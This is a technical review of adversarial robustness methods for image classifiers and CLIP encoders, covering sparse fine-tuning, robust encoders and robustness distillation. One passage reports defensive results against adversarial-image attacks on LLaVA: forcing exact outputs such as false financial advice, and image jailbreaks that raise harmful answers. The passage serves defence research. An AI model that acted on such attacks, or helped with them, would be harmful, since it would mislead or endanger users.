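In *Sparse Fine-Tuning for Parameter-Efficient Adversarial Training*, Wang, Ding and Wang (2026) asked which weights an ordinary model has to change to become robust. Their method, SAFT, first runs one epoch of adversarial training and adds up the size of each weight's gradient. It then picks the 5% of weights with the largest totals, freezes the others and adversarially fine-tunes the model for 40 epochs. For transformers, it chooses only among the main weight matrices.

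Robust accuracy depends heavily on which weights are trained. On CIFAR-10 with ViT-B, SAFT reached 44.41% robust accuracy under PGD-20 at 8/255. Training a random 5% of the weights instead gave 11.92%, and training the 5% with the largest gradients on clean images gave 25.36%. The table compares SAFT with full fine-tuning and LoRA under AutoAttack. All the models started from ordinary ImageNet training.

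| Model and target | Full fine-tuning | LoRA | SAFT |
|---|---|---|---|
| ViT-B, CIFAR-10 | 41.16% | 38.63% | 41.61% |
| ViT-S, CIFAR-10 | 40.53% | 34.97% | 38.47% |
| Swin-B, CIFAR-10 | 35.92% | 29.85% | 33.20% |
| ViT-B, CIFAR-100 | 22.58% | 19.76% | 21.80% |
| ViT-B, Tiny-ImageNet | 14.92% | 4.89% | 14.34% |

SAFT is always within 3 points of full fine-tuning and ahead of LoRA. Wang and colleagues attribute LoRA's collapse on Tiny-ImageNet to the distance between that dataset and the pretraining data. This explanation is odd because Tiny-ImageNet is a small version of ImageNet, on which the model was pretrained. LoRA also failed on Caltech256 when Hua and colleagues started from an ordinary pretrained model (0.28% for Swin-B). Neither team tried LoRA with a gradual increase in ε.

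SAFT reduced peak memory from 6.55 to 5.58 GiB, but the time per step stayed about the same (1.11 against 1.12 seconds) because the software still computes every gradient. LoRA was slower, at 1.63 seconds per step.

SAFT also produces much less robust models than methods that start from a robust source. Under AutoAttack on CIFAR-10, full adversarial fine-tuning of the robust Swin-B reached 54.9% accuracy, while SAFT with an ordinary Swin-B reached 33.20%. Some of that difference comes from image size, since Wang and colleagues kept the images at 32 pixels and Hua and colleagues enlarged them. Wang and colleagues did not apply SAFT to a robust source, where freezing 95% of the weights might preserve more of the existing robustness.

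### When robust pretraining pays for itself

Suppose a developer has n target tasks. Let P be the cost of ordinary pretraining and F the cost of ordinary fine-tuning on one task, and let adversarial training multiply either cost by nine, as in the count for ten-step TRADES. The two routes cost

$$\text{robust pretraining, clean fine-tuning: } 9P+nF$$
$$\text{ordinary pretraining, adversarial fine-tuning: } P+9nF$$

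The first takes less compute when 8nF is greater than 8P, or n is greater than P/F. Replacing the nine with any other multiple would give the same answer, as long as it applied to both stages.

P/F is large for ImageNet models. Several robust models described earlier were trained for 300 epochs, which takes 384 million image presentations. Hua and colleagues fine-tuned for 20 epochs on CIFAR-10, which is about 1 million presentations at the same image size, and for 40 epochs on the 14,649 training images of Caltech256, which is about 586,000. Robust pretraining would save as much compute as it used after 384 tasks like CIFAR-10 or 655 like Caltech256.

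In practice, the multiples for pretraining and fine-tuning differ. If pretraining uses a three-step attack (3 times the ordinary compute) and fine-tuning uses a seven-step attack (5.7 times), the break-even point is 2P/4.7F, or about 0.43 P/F, which is 165 tasks like CIFAR-10. But a developer can usually download an ordinary model for free, so with a multiple of nine throughout, the second route takes only 9nF. The savings in fine-tuning then have to make up for the full 9P of robust pretraining, and the break-even point rises to 9P/8F, or 432 tasks.

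Few developers have hundreds of tasks, but they can use a robust model that someone else has released. They then don't have to train either source model, so clean fine-tuning saves 8F from the first task onwards. One organisation can do the pretraining, and hundreds of others can use the result.

Starting from a robust model saves computation only if its robustness survives clean fine-tuning. It doesn't survive full fine-tuning, so the method has to be linear probing or something close to it. On Caltech256, clean linear probing of the robust Swin-B gave 47.10% robust accuracy, compared with 34.77% from adversarial full fine-tuning of the ordinary one. Ngnawé and colleagues got 38.67% from an ordinary Swin with their schedule at the same limit. On CIFAR-10, linear probing gave only 21.91%, compared with 51.79% from adversarial full fine-tuning. All these figures come from ten-step attacks.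 If AutoAttack lowered the robust accuracy of linear probing here as much as it did on Stanford Dogs, most of the lead over adversarial fine-tuning on Caltech256 would disappear.

A developer who has a released robust model and enough compute for adversarial fine-tuning should usually fine-tune that model adversarially. This takes no more compute than adversarially fine-tuning an ordinary model, and it gave higher robust accuracy in every comparison by Hua and colleagues. It may take less, since Hendrycks and colleagues needed only five epochs to beat 100 epochs of adversarial training from scratch.

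## Tests of robust image-text models on datasets they were not trained on

All the methods in the previous section train at least a new final layer on the target dataset. CLIP can classify images from a new dataset without any such training. It has an image encoder φ, which turns an image into a vector, and a text encoder ψ, which turns a piece of text into a vector of the same length. Training on 400 million images with captions taught the two encoders to give matching images and texts similar vectors. For an image x, CLIP picks the class k whose text t_k, such as "A photo of a cat", has the highest cosine similarity with the image:

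$$\arg\max_k \; \cos\big(\phi(x),\, \psi(t_k)\big)$$

The cosine depends only on the directions of the two vectors. If it is 0.29 for "cat" and 0.24 for "dog", CLIP classifies the image as "cat". An attacker tries to make "dog" score higher by changing the pixels, which doesn't affect the text vectors.

Researchers can test robustness transfer directly by making the image encoder robust on one dataset and then attacking it on many others. CLIP probably saw pictures similar to those in the other datasets during its original training, but that training gave it almost no robustness that could transfer. Schlarmann, Singh and colleagues (2024) found in *Robust CLIP* that an attack limited to pixel changes of 2/255 reduced the original CLIP's accuracy on ImageNet from 74.9% to 0.0%, and its average accuracy on 13 other datasets from 73.1% to 0.0%.

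### Ways to make the image encoder robust

*TeCoA*, which Mao and colleagues proposed in 2023, is ordinary adversarial training applied to CLIP. It attacks ImageNet photographs and fine-tunes the image encoder to match each attacked image with the text for its correct class. Training uses only 1,000 fixed class texts, so the encoder can distort features that only other classes need. The length of the image vector can also change freely because the loss doesn't depend on it. This doesn't affect classification by cosine similarity, but it can cause errors in a larger model that uses the whole vector.

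*FARE*, the method of Schlarmann and colleagues, uses no labels or text. It trains the new encoder φ to give an attacked image z nearly the same vector as the original encoder φ_Org gives the clean image x:

$$L_{\text{FARE}}(\phi,x)=\max_{\|z-x\|_\infty\le\varepsilon}\;\big\|\phi(z)-\phi_{\text{Org}}(x)\big\|_2^2$$

The unaltered image is one of the allowed choices of z, so a small loss also means that the clean image's vector has barely moved. Its cosine with any text's vector is therefore nearly unchanged. If the original image vector has length 10 and the new one is 0.5 away, a theorem in the paper limits the change in any cosine to 2 × 0.5/10 = 0.1.

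Attacks of size 4/255 moved the original encoder's vectors by an average squared distance of 904. With FARE, the average squared distance from the original clean vectors was 82 for attacked images and 48 for clean ones. With TeCoA, it was 335 for attacked images and 293 for clean ones, so most of the distortion was there before any attack.

In *Double Visual Defense*, Wang, Xie and colleagues (2025) trained the image encoder of *ΔCLIP* adversarially from the start of its training. They first trained a text encoder on clean data and froze it. They then trained the image encoder on attacked web images with a contrastive loss, which rewards the model for matching each image with its own caption rather than with others in the batch. Half the captions came from the web and half from a language model. During training, they increased the image width from 112 pixels to 224 and then 336, and the number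 of attack steps from two to four. The attack limit was 4/255 at first and 8/255 in the last stage.

Two newer methods keep the fine-tuning short but use richer text than class names. *Quality Text, Robust Vision* (Waseda, Sugawara and Echizen, 2025) introduces one of them, QT-AFT, which adds a contrastive term to FARE's loss. A second model describes each ImageNet photograph in about 50 words, and the attack moves the image's vector away from the description's vector as well as from its own original position. The method uses descriptions because an attack on the class name leaves much of the image's other content intact. In CLIP's vector space, such an attack lowered the image's average cosine similarity with the class text from 0.285 to 0.120, but with the description only from 0.313 to 0.203.

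In *Finetune Like You Pretrain*, Xing, Wang and colleagues (2026) replaced ImageNet with one million web images and their captions. Their method, *AdvFLYP*, fine-tunes CLIP on attacked versions of these images, using the same contrastive loss as CLIP's original training. The full version adds two penalties that limit how far an attack can move the image vectors and the matching probabilities.

The table compares the data and compute that the five methods use. In an encoder's name, B, L and H stand for base, large and huge, and the number is the width in pixels of the patches the encoder cuts an image into.

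| Method | Image encoder | Images for adversarial training | Attack steps | Reported compute |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TeCoA and FARE, as trained by Schlarmann and colleagues | ViT-L/14 | 1.28 million from ImageNet, two epochs | 10 | About 0.2% of CLIP's original training |
| QT-AFT | ViT-B/16 | The same, with generated captions | 10 | None given |
| AdvFLYP | ViT-B/32 | 1 million from the web, repeated until progress stops | 2 | One A100 GPU, no time given |
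| ΔCLIP | ViT-H/14 | About 5.76 billion presentations from the web | 2 to 4 | About a week on a TPU v4-512 pod |

ΔCLIP processes about 2,250 times as many images in training as FARE does. The difference in compute is smaller, because most of ΔCLIP's images have a quarter of the area and its attacks take fewer steps. If compute grows in proportion to image area, ΔCLIP would take roughly 260 to 280 times as much as FARE with encoders of equal size, and ΔCLIP's encoder is larger. The lower figure uses the T + 1 rule, and the higher one uses the count that skips unused weight gradients.

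### Accuracy on ImageNet and on other datasets

No single study tests all five methods, so the next table combines results from four studies. Only rows from the same study are directly comparable. The number of datasets not used in training identifies the study: 13 for Schlarmann and colleagues, nine for Wang and colleagues, 16 for Waseda and colleagues, and 14 for Xing and colleagues. Each cell gives clean and then robust accuracy in percent. "APGD" means the two PGD versions in AutoAttack. Wang and colleagues don't report an average, so the table gives the mean of their nine published results.

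| Method | Image encoder | Attack | ImageNet | Other datasets |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original CLIP | ViT-L/14 | APGD, 4/255 | 74.9 / 0.0 | 73.1 / 0.0 (13) |
| TeCoA | ViT-L/14 | APGD, 4/255 | 75.2 / 44.3 | 54.2 / 31.9 (13) |
| FARE | ViT-L/14 | APGD, 4/255 | 70.4 / 33.3 | 61.1 / 32.4 (13) |
| TeCoA | ViT-L/14 | APGD, 4/255 | 74.9 / 42.5 | 47.8 / 23.3 (9) |
| FARE | ViT-L/14 | APGD, 4/255 | 70.8 / 35.4 | 56.6 / 23.8 (9) |
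| ΔCLIP | ViT-H/14 | APGD, 4/255 | 74.8 / 60.0 | 73.0 / 56.3 (9) |
| TeCoA | ViT-B/16 | AutoAttack, 4/255 | 63.3 / 32.8 | 43.3 / 21.8 (16) |
| FARE | ViT-B/16 | AutoAttack, 4/255 | 50.6 / 20.0 | 50.3 / 22.4 (16) |
| QT-AFT | ViT-B/16 | AutoAttack, 4/255 | 51.9 / 19.6 | 51.6 / 25.8 (16) |
| PMG-AFT (TeCoA with a penalty for departing from CLIP's outputs) | ViT-B/32 | AutoAttack, 1/255 | 61.7 / 37.2 | 54.3 / 33.9 (14) |
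| AdvFLYP, full version | ViT-B/32 | AutoAttack, 1/255 | 52.4 / 29.5 | 55.8 / 37.7 (14) |

Robustness transfers to datasets not used in adversarial training, but very unevenly. A ViT-L/14 model trained with FARE had a robust accuracy of 64.1% on Caltech101, a dataset of everyday objects, but only 12.7% on a dataset of car models and 2.6% on one of aircraft variants.

TeCoA is much more robust than FARE on ImageNet but no more robust on the 13 other datasets, where FARE's clean accuracy is about 7 points higher. FARE's half-point lead in average robust accuracy on those 13 datasets is not meaningful, because it comes almost entirely from PCAM, a set of medical images with two classes. FARE scores 50.0% on PCAM without an attack and 50.2% with one, about what a model would get by always giving the same answer. Without PCAM, the averages are 31.0% for FARE and 30.9% for TeCoA.

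PCAM also distorts a result for QT-AFT. On ViT-L/14, QT-AFT's average robust accuracy over 12 datasets was 24.7%, slightly below FARE's 25.5% and TeCoA's 25.0%. Without PCAM, QT-AFT led with 24.3%, against 23.5% for FARE and 22.9% for TeCoA, though its lead was smaller than on ViT-B/16.

ΔCLIP's lead is far larger. It reached 88.0% robust accuracy on car models without training on the target data. The best ConvNeXt fine-tuned on car models in the previous section reached 74.1% under a weaker attack with the same limit. On aircraft, ΔCLIP reached only 30.4%, about half the best fine-tuned result. It also did badly on EuroSAT, a set of satellite images in ten classes, with 5.0% robust accuracy against FARE's 11.1%, where random guessing would be expected to get 10%.

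A weak attack can reverse these comparisons. In tests by Xing and colleagues, TGA-ZSR, another variant of TeCoA, had 37.9% robust accuracy under PGD-10, the highest of the earlier methods they compared. Under AutoAttack it had 0.07%, a clear case of gradient masking.

The training recipe also matters. At 1/255 on ViT-B/32, Schlarmann and colleagues measured 38.0% average robust accuracy for FARE on 13 datasets, while Xing and colleagues measured 21.0% on 14 datasets with a version they trained themselves. Xing and colleagues used two attack steps instead of ten and a higher learning rate. TeCoA's results differed by only 6 points between the two studies, so FARE may depend more than TeCoA on a strong attack during training.

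### Does light fine-tuning overfit to ImageNet?

Wang and colleagues hypothesise that short adversarial fine-tuning overfits severely to ImageNet, whose images they consider too uniform. TeCoA's results fit this hypothesis. When Schlarmann and colleagues trained it with a perturbation limit of 2/255, its clean accuracy on ImageNet rose from CLIP's 74.9% to 80.2%, while its average on the other datasets fell from 73.1% to 60.0%.

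But overfitting to ImageNet can't explain most of ΔCLIP's advantage. If overfitting were the only problem with TeCoA and FARE, which were fine-tuned on ImageNet images, they should do well on ImageNet. Yet ΔCLIP's robust accuracy there is 17.5 points higher than TeCoA's and 24.6 points higher than FARE's.

A fair test would fine-tune the same pretrained CLIP on either ImageNet or an equal number of web images, with the same encoder, image size, loss, kind of text, attack and number of updates. A separate experiment could then increase only the number of images. ΔCLIP and FARE differ in nearly all of these respects. They also differ in the data behind their ordinary abilities, which matters a great deal even without adversarial training. When classifying car models, OpenAI's CLIP has 77.9% clean accuracy, while OpenCLIP, an open copy with an encoder of the same size trained on different web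 data, has 89.6%.

Xing and colleagues came closest to a fair test by fine-tuning the same ViT-B/32 on three kinds of data, in similar amounts. The table gives robust accuracy under AutoAttack at 1/255.

| Images and text for fine-tuning | ImageNet | 14 other datasets |
|---|---|---|
| ImageNet with class names (PMG-AFT) | 37.2% | 33.9% |
| ImageNet with generated captions | 34.3% | 36.9% |
| Web images with their own captions (AdvFLYP) | 29.5% | 37.7% |

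Replacing class names with captions added 3.0 points on the other datasets, and replacing the ImageNet photographs with web images added another 0.8. The first comparison also changes the loss and adds a penalty on the image vectors, but neither seems to explain the gain. Adding that penalty to PMG-AFT left its accuracy at 33.9%, and using the contrastive loss with class names gave 33.3%. The narrow labels therefore seem to do more harm than the narrow selection of photographs. Waseda and colleagues found the same pattern in QT-AFT, where replacing captions with class names raised robust accuracy from 19.6% to 26.9% on ImageNet but lowered it from 25.8% to 23.3% elsewhere.

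There is also some overfitting to ImageNet's photographs. Under PGD-10, PMG-AFT beat AdvFLYP by 8 points on ImageNet but was slightly behind on four datasets that show many of the same classes as sketches, artworks or objects in unusual positions.

Most of the loss in clean accuracy evidently comes from training on attacked images, whatever their source. When Xing and colleagues fine-tuned CLIP on 100,000 clean ImageNet images, its average clean accuracy on the 14 datasets fell by only 1.6 points. With adversarial fine-tuning, it fell by 7.8 points for PMG-AFT and by 6.2 for AdvFLYP, which never used ImageNet.

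I think the overfitting is real but small. In the controlled comparison, richer text and more varied images together add about 4 points of robust accuracy, whereas ΔCLIP leads FARE by 32 points on its nine datasets. The rest of that lead presumably comes from more training, a larger encoder, larger images and different original data, but no experiment has separated their effects. More varied data may also help more at ΔCLIP's scale than with a million images. Xing and colleagues found that clean and robust accuracy both kept rising as they increased the number of web images to one million.

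### Replacing the encoder of a larger model

Many models that answer questions about pictures contain CLIP's image encoder. LLaVA-1.5, for example, passes the encoder's vectors through a small connecting network to a language model. Schlarmann and colleagues replaced the encoder in LLaVA-1.5 with a robust one trained at 4/255 and left everything else unchanged. The table gives the model's scores on clean images and under attack at 4/255. Scores for the two captioning tasks are CIDEr, which measures agreement with captions written by people and can exceed 100. Scores for the two question-answering tasks are accuracy in percent.

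| Task | Original CLIP | TeCoA | FARE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Captions, COCO | 115.5 / 3.1 | 88.3 / 35.3 | 102.4 / 40.9 |
| Captions, Flickr30k | 77.5 / 1.0 | 48.6 / 19.5 | 61.6 / 22.8 |
| Questions about text in images, TextVQA | 37.1 / 0.0 | 20.7 / 9.3 | 27.6 / 10.9 |
| General questions, VQAv2 | 74.5 / 0.0 | 63.2 / 31.7 | 68.3 / 30.5 |

Robustness improved on all four tasks without new training. Under attack, LLaVA with FARE still keeps only about a third of the original clean score on COCO. Clean performance fell by 8% on general questions and by 26% on questions about text in images. FARE loses less clean performance than TeCoA on every task, as expected if the rest of LLaVA relies on the original vectors. FARE's loss uses only one summary vector per image, while LLaVA uses the vectors for all the patches from an earlier layer, so some robustness also spread to vectors that the loss did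 not use directly.

OpenFlamingo, which has a different language model, benefited less. With FARE, its average score under attack on the same four tasks rose from 0.4 to 14.3, and its clean average fell from 53.0 to 47.5.

FARE trained at 2/255 kept more of LLaVA's clean performance (109.9 on COCO and 71.7% on VQAv2) but was less robust against attacks at 4/255 (31.0 and 23.0%).

The replacement works better against an attacker who wants LLaVA to output an exact sentence, such as false financial advice. Schlarmann and colleagues tried six target texts on 25 images each, with 10,000 attack steps per image. The attack succeeded every time with the original encoder and never with TeCoA or FARE trained at 4/255. Zero successes in 150 attempts is compatible with a true rate of up to about 2%. But with much larger changes to the image, at 16/255, Wang and colleagues measured success rates of 65.0%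 for FARE and 26.7% for TeCoA. TeCoA's lower rate may partly reflect poor use of the image, since its captions matched the pictures less well even when the attack failed.

Robust encoders also stopped attacks from transferring between models. On images made to fool OpenFlamingo with the original encoder, LLaVA's COCO score fell to 25.5 with that same encoder but was 108.8 with the FARE encoder.

The benefit was smaller against jailbreaks. When shown ordinary images, LLaVA gave harmful answers to 12 of 40 harmful requests with the original encoder and 13 with FARE. Adversarial images with perturbations limited to 16/255 raised the count to 24 with the original encoder but only to 15 with FARE. At 64/255, the counts were 36 and 23. The robust encoder can reduce the effect of adversarial images, but it doesn't make the language model itself safer or defend against attacks in the text. Schlarmann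 and colleagues call these results preliminary because stronger jailbreaks may exist.

Robust training also lowered scores on clean images in other tests. On POPE, which tests whether a model can tell if a given object is in a picture, LLaVA's F1 score (a combined measure of missed objects and false alarms) fell from 84.5 to 76.3 with FARE and to 72.2 with TeCoA. Its accuracy on science questions with images fell only slightly with FARE, from 64.5% to 62.3%.

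Wang and colleagues report much better figures for LLaVA with ΔCLIP, including 120.1 on clean COCO images and 100.1 under attack at 4/255. However, they trained LLaVA with the new encoder rather than swapping it into an unchanged model. They also tried adversarial training on LLaVA itself. With ΔCLIP as the encoder and a training limit of 8/255, this raised VQAv2 accuracy under an 8/255 attack from 41.1% to 52.4% but lowered clean accuracy from 74.8% to 69.5%. With the ordinary CLIP encoder, the same kind of training failed completely.

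## Experiments that pass robustness from a teacher model to a student

FARE is a form of distillation, with the original CLIP as the teacher and the new image encoder as the student. That teacher is not robust, so the student's robustness has to come from the attacks during training. Imitating a robust teacher might be enough to make a student robust without those attacks. If so, a developer could run adversarial training once and then produce any number of robust students, each with about as much compute as ordinary training.

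### Students that see only clean images

Ordinary distillation trains the student to match the teacher's probabilities for every class, not just the correct label:

$$\min_{\theta}\;\mathbb{E}_{x}\Big[\mathrm{KL}\big(S_\theta^{t}(x),\,T^{t}(x)\big)\Big]$$

S and T are the student's and teacher's probabilities for image x, and the KL divergence measures how much they differ. The temperature t divides the logits before the model turns them into probabilities. Logits of 6, 3 and 0 for cat, dog and truck give probabilities of 95%, 5% and 0.2% at t = 1, but 67%, 24% and 9% at t = 3. A higher temperature makes it easier for the student to learn how the teacher ranks the wrong classes.

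In *Adversarially Robust Distillation*, Goldblum, Fowl and colleagues (2019) tested whether several teachers could pass robustness to MobileNetV2, a network with 2.3 million parameters that is small enough to run on phones. The student was trained only on clean images. The table gives accuracy on clean images and under PGD-20 attacks at 8/255.

| Teacher | Teacher's accuracy | Student's accuracy |
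|---|---|---|
| Ordinary ResNet-18, CIFAR-10 | 94.75 / 0.0 | 93.53 / 0.0 |
| PGD-trained ResNet-18, CIFAR-10 | 76.54 / 44.46 | 76.86 / 38.21 |
| PGD-trained WideResNet, CIFAR-10 | 84.41 / 45.75 | 92.49 / 5.46 |
| TRADES-trained WideResNet, CIFAR-10 | 84.92 / 56.61 | 85.60 / 21.69 |
| PGD-trained WideResNet, CIFAR-100 | 59.90 / 28.36 | 25.54 / 1.30 |

The robust ResNet-18 passed most of its robustness to the student. The two WideResNets were more robust but passed on much less, and almost no robustness transferred on CIFAR-100.

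The student with 5.46% robust accuracy is 8 points more accurate on clean images than its teacher, so it can't be imitating the teacher closely. A possible reason for its low robustness is that a large teacher can fit its training images so well that its outputs on them are almost the same as the labels. A student that copies those outputs is then doing something close to ordinary training. Mixing the true labels into the distillation loss has a similar effect. When Goldblum and colleagues gave the labels a weight of 5% and the ResNet-18 teacher 95%, the student's clean accuracy rose to 91.58% and its robust accuracy fell to 9.65%.

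The CIFAR-100 student failed in a different way. It barely learned the task, reaching 25.54% clean accuracy. Giving the labels a 5% weight raised its clean accuracy to 75.94% but left it with 0.02% robust accuracy.

When clean distillation works, it saves a lot of time. Training the MobileNetV2 student took 5.13 hours, compared with 41.09 hours for adversarial training with a ten-step attack. These figures exclude the time to train the teacher, but a developer can use the same teacher for many students.

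### Robustness that depends on the temperature

Some of the robustness that students seem to inherit may be gradient masking. In *Transferring Adversarial Robustness Through Robust Representation Matching*, Vaishnavi, Eykholt and Rahmati (2022) repeated the experiment with a ResNet-50 student, a temperature of 30 and attacks limited to a Euclidean distance of 1. When they attacked the student at the normal temperature of 1, it looked about as robust as Goldblum and colleagues had reported. When they attacked it at temperature 30, its robust accuracy was 20.89% with a VGG11 teacher and 2.83% with a ResNet-18 teacher, compared with around 50% for each teacher.

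The temperature only rescales the logits, so both attacks were on the same classifier, but very large logits can make its gradients too small for an attack to use. A model that gives cat, dog and truck probabilities of 95%, 5% and 0.2% at temperature 30 has logits of 180, 90 and 0. At temperature 1, those logits give "dog" a probability of about 10⁻³⁹, and the gradient vanishes. Attacking at temperature 30 restores it. Carlini and Wagner had used the same method to break defensive distillation, an earlier defense that distilled ordinary models at high temperature.

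Vaishnavi and colleagues conclude that ordinary distillation isn't a feasible way to transfer robustness, but this may be too strong. They write that they also trained the teacher at temperature 30, which would give it very large logits for the student to copy. Goldblum and colleagues describe their teachers as standard adversarially trained models. If Goldblum's group used the high temperature only during distillation, training would not have pushed their students toward such large logits.

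They also distilled one student at temperature 1, where training and attack use the same temperature. It still had 35.44% robust accuracy, against 38.21% at temperature 30, so the temperature can't explain most of the robustness. But PGD-20 is a fairly weak test, and a result under AutoAttack would be stronger evidence.

### Attacking the student as it learns

Adversarial distillation adds an inner attack to the student's training. Goldblum and colleagues' method, adversarially robust distillation (ARD), minimises

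$$\mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\Big[\alpha t^2\,\mathrm{KL}\big(S_\theta^t(x+\delta),\,T^t(x)\big)+(1-\alpha)\,L\big(S_\theta^t(x),\,y\big)\Big]$$

where δ is the change that a ten-step PGD attack finds against the student. The teacher sees only the clean image, and the student has to give the same output on the attacked one. L is the ordinary loss on the true label, α sets the balance between the two terms, and t² makes up for the smaller gradients at high temperature. Most of the experiments used α = 1, which removes the ordinary loss.

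The MobileNetV2 student reached 50.22% robust accuracy using ARD with the robust ResNet-18 as teacher, compared with 38.21% using clean distillation from the same teacher and 46.90% using adversarial training without a teacher. On CIFAR-100, the ARD student reached 27.64%, compared with 28.36% for its teacher and 22.80% for adversarial training alone.

Most of this robustness comes from the attack, not the teacher. When Goldblum and colleagues replaced the robust teacher with an ordinary ResNet-18 that had no robustness, the ARD student still reached 44.61%, less than 6 points below its result with the robust teacher.

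ARD therefore doesn't reduce the computation needed for training. The student took 41.06 hours to train, the same as with adversarial training, and the teacher needs training too. The benefit is a small model that is more robust than direct training would make it. The student needed 1.4% of the arithmetic of a WideResNet teacher to classify an image, which matters if the model has to run on a phone.

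A faster version combines ARD with free training. It took 5.15 hours and reached 37.07% robust accuracy with the TRADES-trained WideResNet as teacher. Clean distillation from the same teacher took about as long and reached 21.69%. The full version of ARD reached 50.42%, about 13 points higher than the faster version.

#### RSLAD

ARD uses the true label in its attack, even when α = 1. In Zi, Zhao and colleagues (2021), in *Revisiting Adversarial Robustness Distillation*, the teacher's probabilities replace the label everywhere. The method, robust soft label adversarial distillation (RSLAD), minimises

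$$(1-\alpha)\,\mathrm{KL}\big(S(x),T(x)\big)+\alpha\,\mathrm{KL}\big(S(x'),T(x)\big)$$

The attack searches for the image x′ on which the student's output differs most from the teacher's output on the clean image x. The temperature stays at 1.

The table gives robust accuracy under AutoAttack at 8/255. The teachers were WideResNets with 53.08% on CIFAR-10 and 30.03% on CIFAR-100.

| Method | ResNet-18, CIFAR-10 | MobileNetV2, CIFAR-10 | ResNet-18, CIFAR-100 | MobileNetV2, CIFAR-100 |
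|---|---|---|---|---|
| PGD training | 45.83% | 46.32% | 21.79% | 24.71% |
| TRADES | 49.23% | 47.17% | 23.94% | 24.16% |
| ARD | 49.19% | 48.34% | 25.65% | 25.53% |
| RSLAD | 51.49% | 50.17% | 26.70% | 26.12% |

RSLAD beats TRADES by 2 to 3 points in every column. ARD's advantage is less clear, because on CIFAR-10 it is no better than TRADES for the ResNet-18 student. Part of RSLAD's lead over ARD comes from training for 300 epochs instead of 200. When Zi and colleagues trained ARD for 300 epochs, its score in the first column rose to 49.70%.

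The teacher's robustness matters more in RSLAD than in ARD. With an ordinary teacher, the ResNet-18 student's robust accuracy was only 42.87%, compared with 47.88% when it was trained without a teacher on smoothed labels, which give a fixed small probability to each wrong class.

### Matching the representation on clean images

Vaishnavi and colleagues returned to clean images but changed what the student copies. They argue that an accurate teacher's final outputs look too much like the true labels to carry much information about robustness. Their method, robust representation matching (RRM), makes the student copy the teacher's representation instead:

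$$\lambda\,L_{\mathrm{CE}}\big(S(x),y\big)+L_R\big(g_S(x),\,g_T(x)\big)$$

The functions g_S and g_T give the two models' representations of the clean image x, and L_R measures how far apart they are, using cosine similarity on CIFAR-10. L_CE is the ordinary loss, which is needed because L_R doesn't train the final layer. The weight on L_CE, λ, is only 0.005 in the experiment below, and a larger weight improves clean accuracy but reduces robustness. If the two representations have different lengths, an extra layer converts one to the length of the other.

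The table compares several ways to train a robust ResNet-50 on CIFAR-10 at 8/255. The "fast recipe" again means the speed-ups of Wong and colleagues, which free training and RRM also used here.

| Method | Minutes | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| PGD training, original recipe | 1,808 | 85.50% | 48.38% |
| PGD training, fast recipe | 193 | 83.73% | 50.47% |
| Free training | 58 | 77.74% | 45.20% |
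| RRM, VGG11 teacher | 30 | 76.17% | 49.30% |
| RRM, ResNet-18 teacher | 32 | 80.32% | 48.67% |

RRM is about 58 times as fast as PGD training with the original recipe, but only about 6 times as fast when both methods use the same speed-ups. Its robust accuracy is within 2 points of the fast PGD model's, and it loses 3 to 8 points of clean accuracy.

These times exclude training the teacher. When it is included, Vaishnavi and colleagues report that RRM is on average 17.5 times as fast as the original recipe and 2.7 times as fast as the fast one. These figures are inconsistent, because the fast recipe was itself 9.4 times as fast as the original. They also report that training both the teacher and the student with RRM takes about as long as free training. A developer who needs only one model therefore saves little time over free training, but gets a more robust model.

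The method lost more accuracy on larger images. On Restricted-ImageNet, which groups some of the ImageNet classes into nine broad ones, a ResNet-50 student learned from a robust AlexNet in 13.7 hours, while adversarial training took 254 hours. But the student's robust accuracy was 67.90%, compared with 84.36% for adversarial training, and its clean accuracy was 88.19%, compared with 95.47%. A VGG16 student lost less than 8 points of robust accuracy.

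RRM's strong results are surprising because its loss compares the teacher and student only on clean images, and two networks can agree on every clean image but react very differently to small changes to those images. The penalty that Shafahi and colleagues used against forgetting was also computed only on clean images, but their model started from robust weights, while an RRM student starts from random ones.

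The evaluation isn't strong enough to remove the doubt. Vaishnavi and colleagues attacked the students with 50 steps of APGD and ten random restarts, but only with the cross-entropy loss. Attacks that use this loss are the most easily weakened by large logits, which the students could have because cosine similarity doesn't limit the length of their representations. Croce and Hein showed how much such an attack can overstate robustness, so RRM needs a test under full AutoAttack before anyone relies on it.

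### Why the most robust teacher is often not the best

Zi and colleagues used RSLAD to train the same ResNet-18 student from six teachers of increasing size. The student's robustness rose with teacher size up to a WideResNet-34-10, then fell with the two larger teachers, even though those were more robust themselves. The researchers called this robust saturation and attributed it to a capacity gap, where a very large network behaves in ways too complex for a small student to copy.

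This experiment can't separate the effect of the teacher's size from the effect of how the teacher was trained. Zi and colleagues trained the four smaller teachers with TRADES and took the two larger ones from another research group, so the training method changed at the same point where the student's robustness began to fall.

Lee and Chung (2025), in *Sample-wise Adaptive Weighting for Transfer Consistency in Adversarial Distillation*, compared a wider range of teachers from RobustBench. They call a teacher effective if its students are on average more robust than a model trained with TRADES, which scored 46.46% here. The table lists four teachers by the first author's name on RobustBench, along with the ResNet-18 students trained from them with RSLAD. Robust accuracy is measured with AutoAttack on CIFAR-10.

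| Teacher | Teacher's robust accuracy | Student's robust accuracy | Transferable examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| WideResNet-34-10 (Chen), effective | 56.94% | 52.21% | 98.1% |
| WideResNet-70-16 (Rebuffi), effective | 64.20% | 50.94% | 67.7% |
| WideResNet-94-16 (Bartoldson), ineffective | 73.71% | 44.07% | 19.9% |
| WideResNet-28-10 (Gowal), ineffective | 63.38% | 41.08% | 14.9% |

The record model of Bartoldson and colleagues is by far the most robust teacher, but its student is 8 points less robust than the student of the least robust teacher. Teacher size doesn't explain how the students rank. The smallest teacher in the table produced the worst student, and one of the two largest produced a good one.

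#### Examples that affect both models

The last column of the table measures how often an attack on the student also affects the teacher. For each training image, Lee and Chung made one adversarial example against the student and one against the teacher. They then gave the student's example to the teacher. The example counted as transferable if the teacher's output on it was at least as close to its output on the teacher's example as to its output on the clean image.

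An example can count as "transferable" without the teacher picking the wrong class, so the condition is weaker than fooling both models. Otherwise, it would be hard to see how a teacher with a share of 98.1% could be robust at all.

When an attack on the student doesn't affect the teacher, the teacher usually puts nearly all its probability on the correct class, so its output gives the student little more information than the label does. Students of such teachers overfit. They kept improving on attacked training images, but their accuracy on attacked test images fell 5 to 7 points between their best and last epochs. Students of the effective teachers lost 0.2 points or less.

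A correlation over a few teachers could have many causes, but Lee and Chung also changed a teacher's confidence directly. As they mixed more of the true label into the outputs of the Rebuffi teacher, which is effective, the student became less stable and overfitted more. This is good evidence that overconfident targets harm the student, whatever makes the teacher confident.

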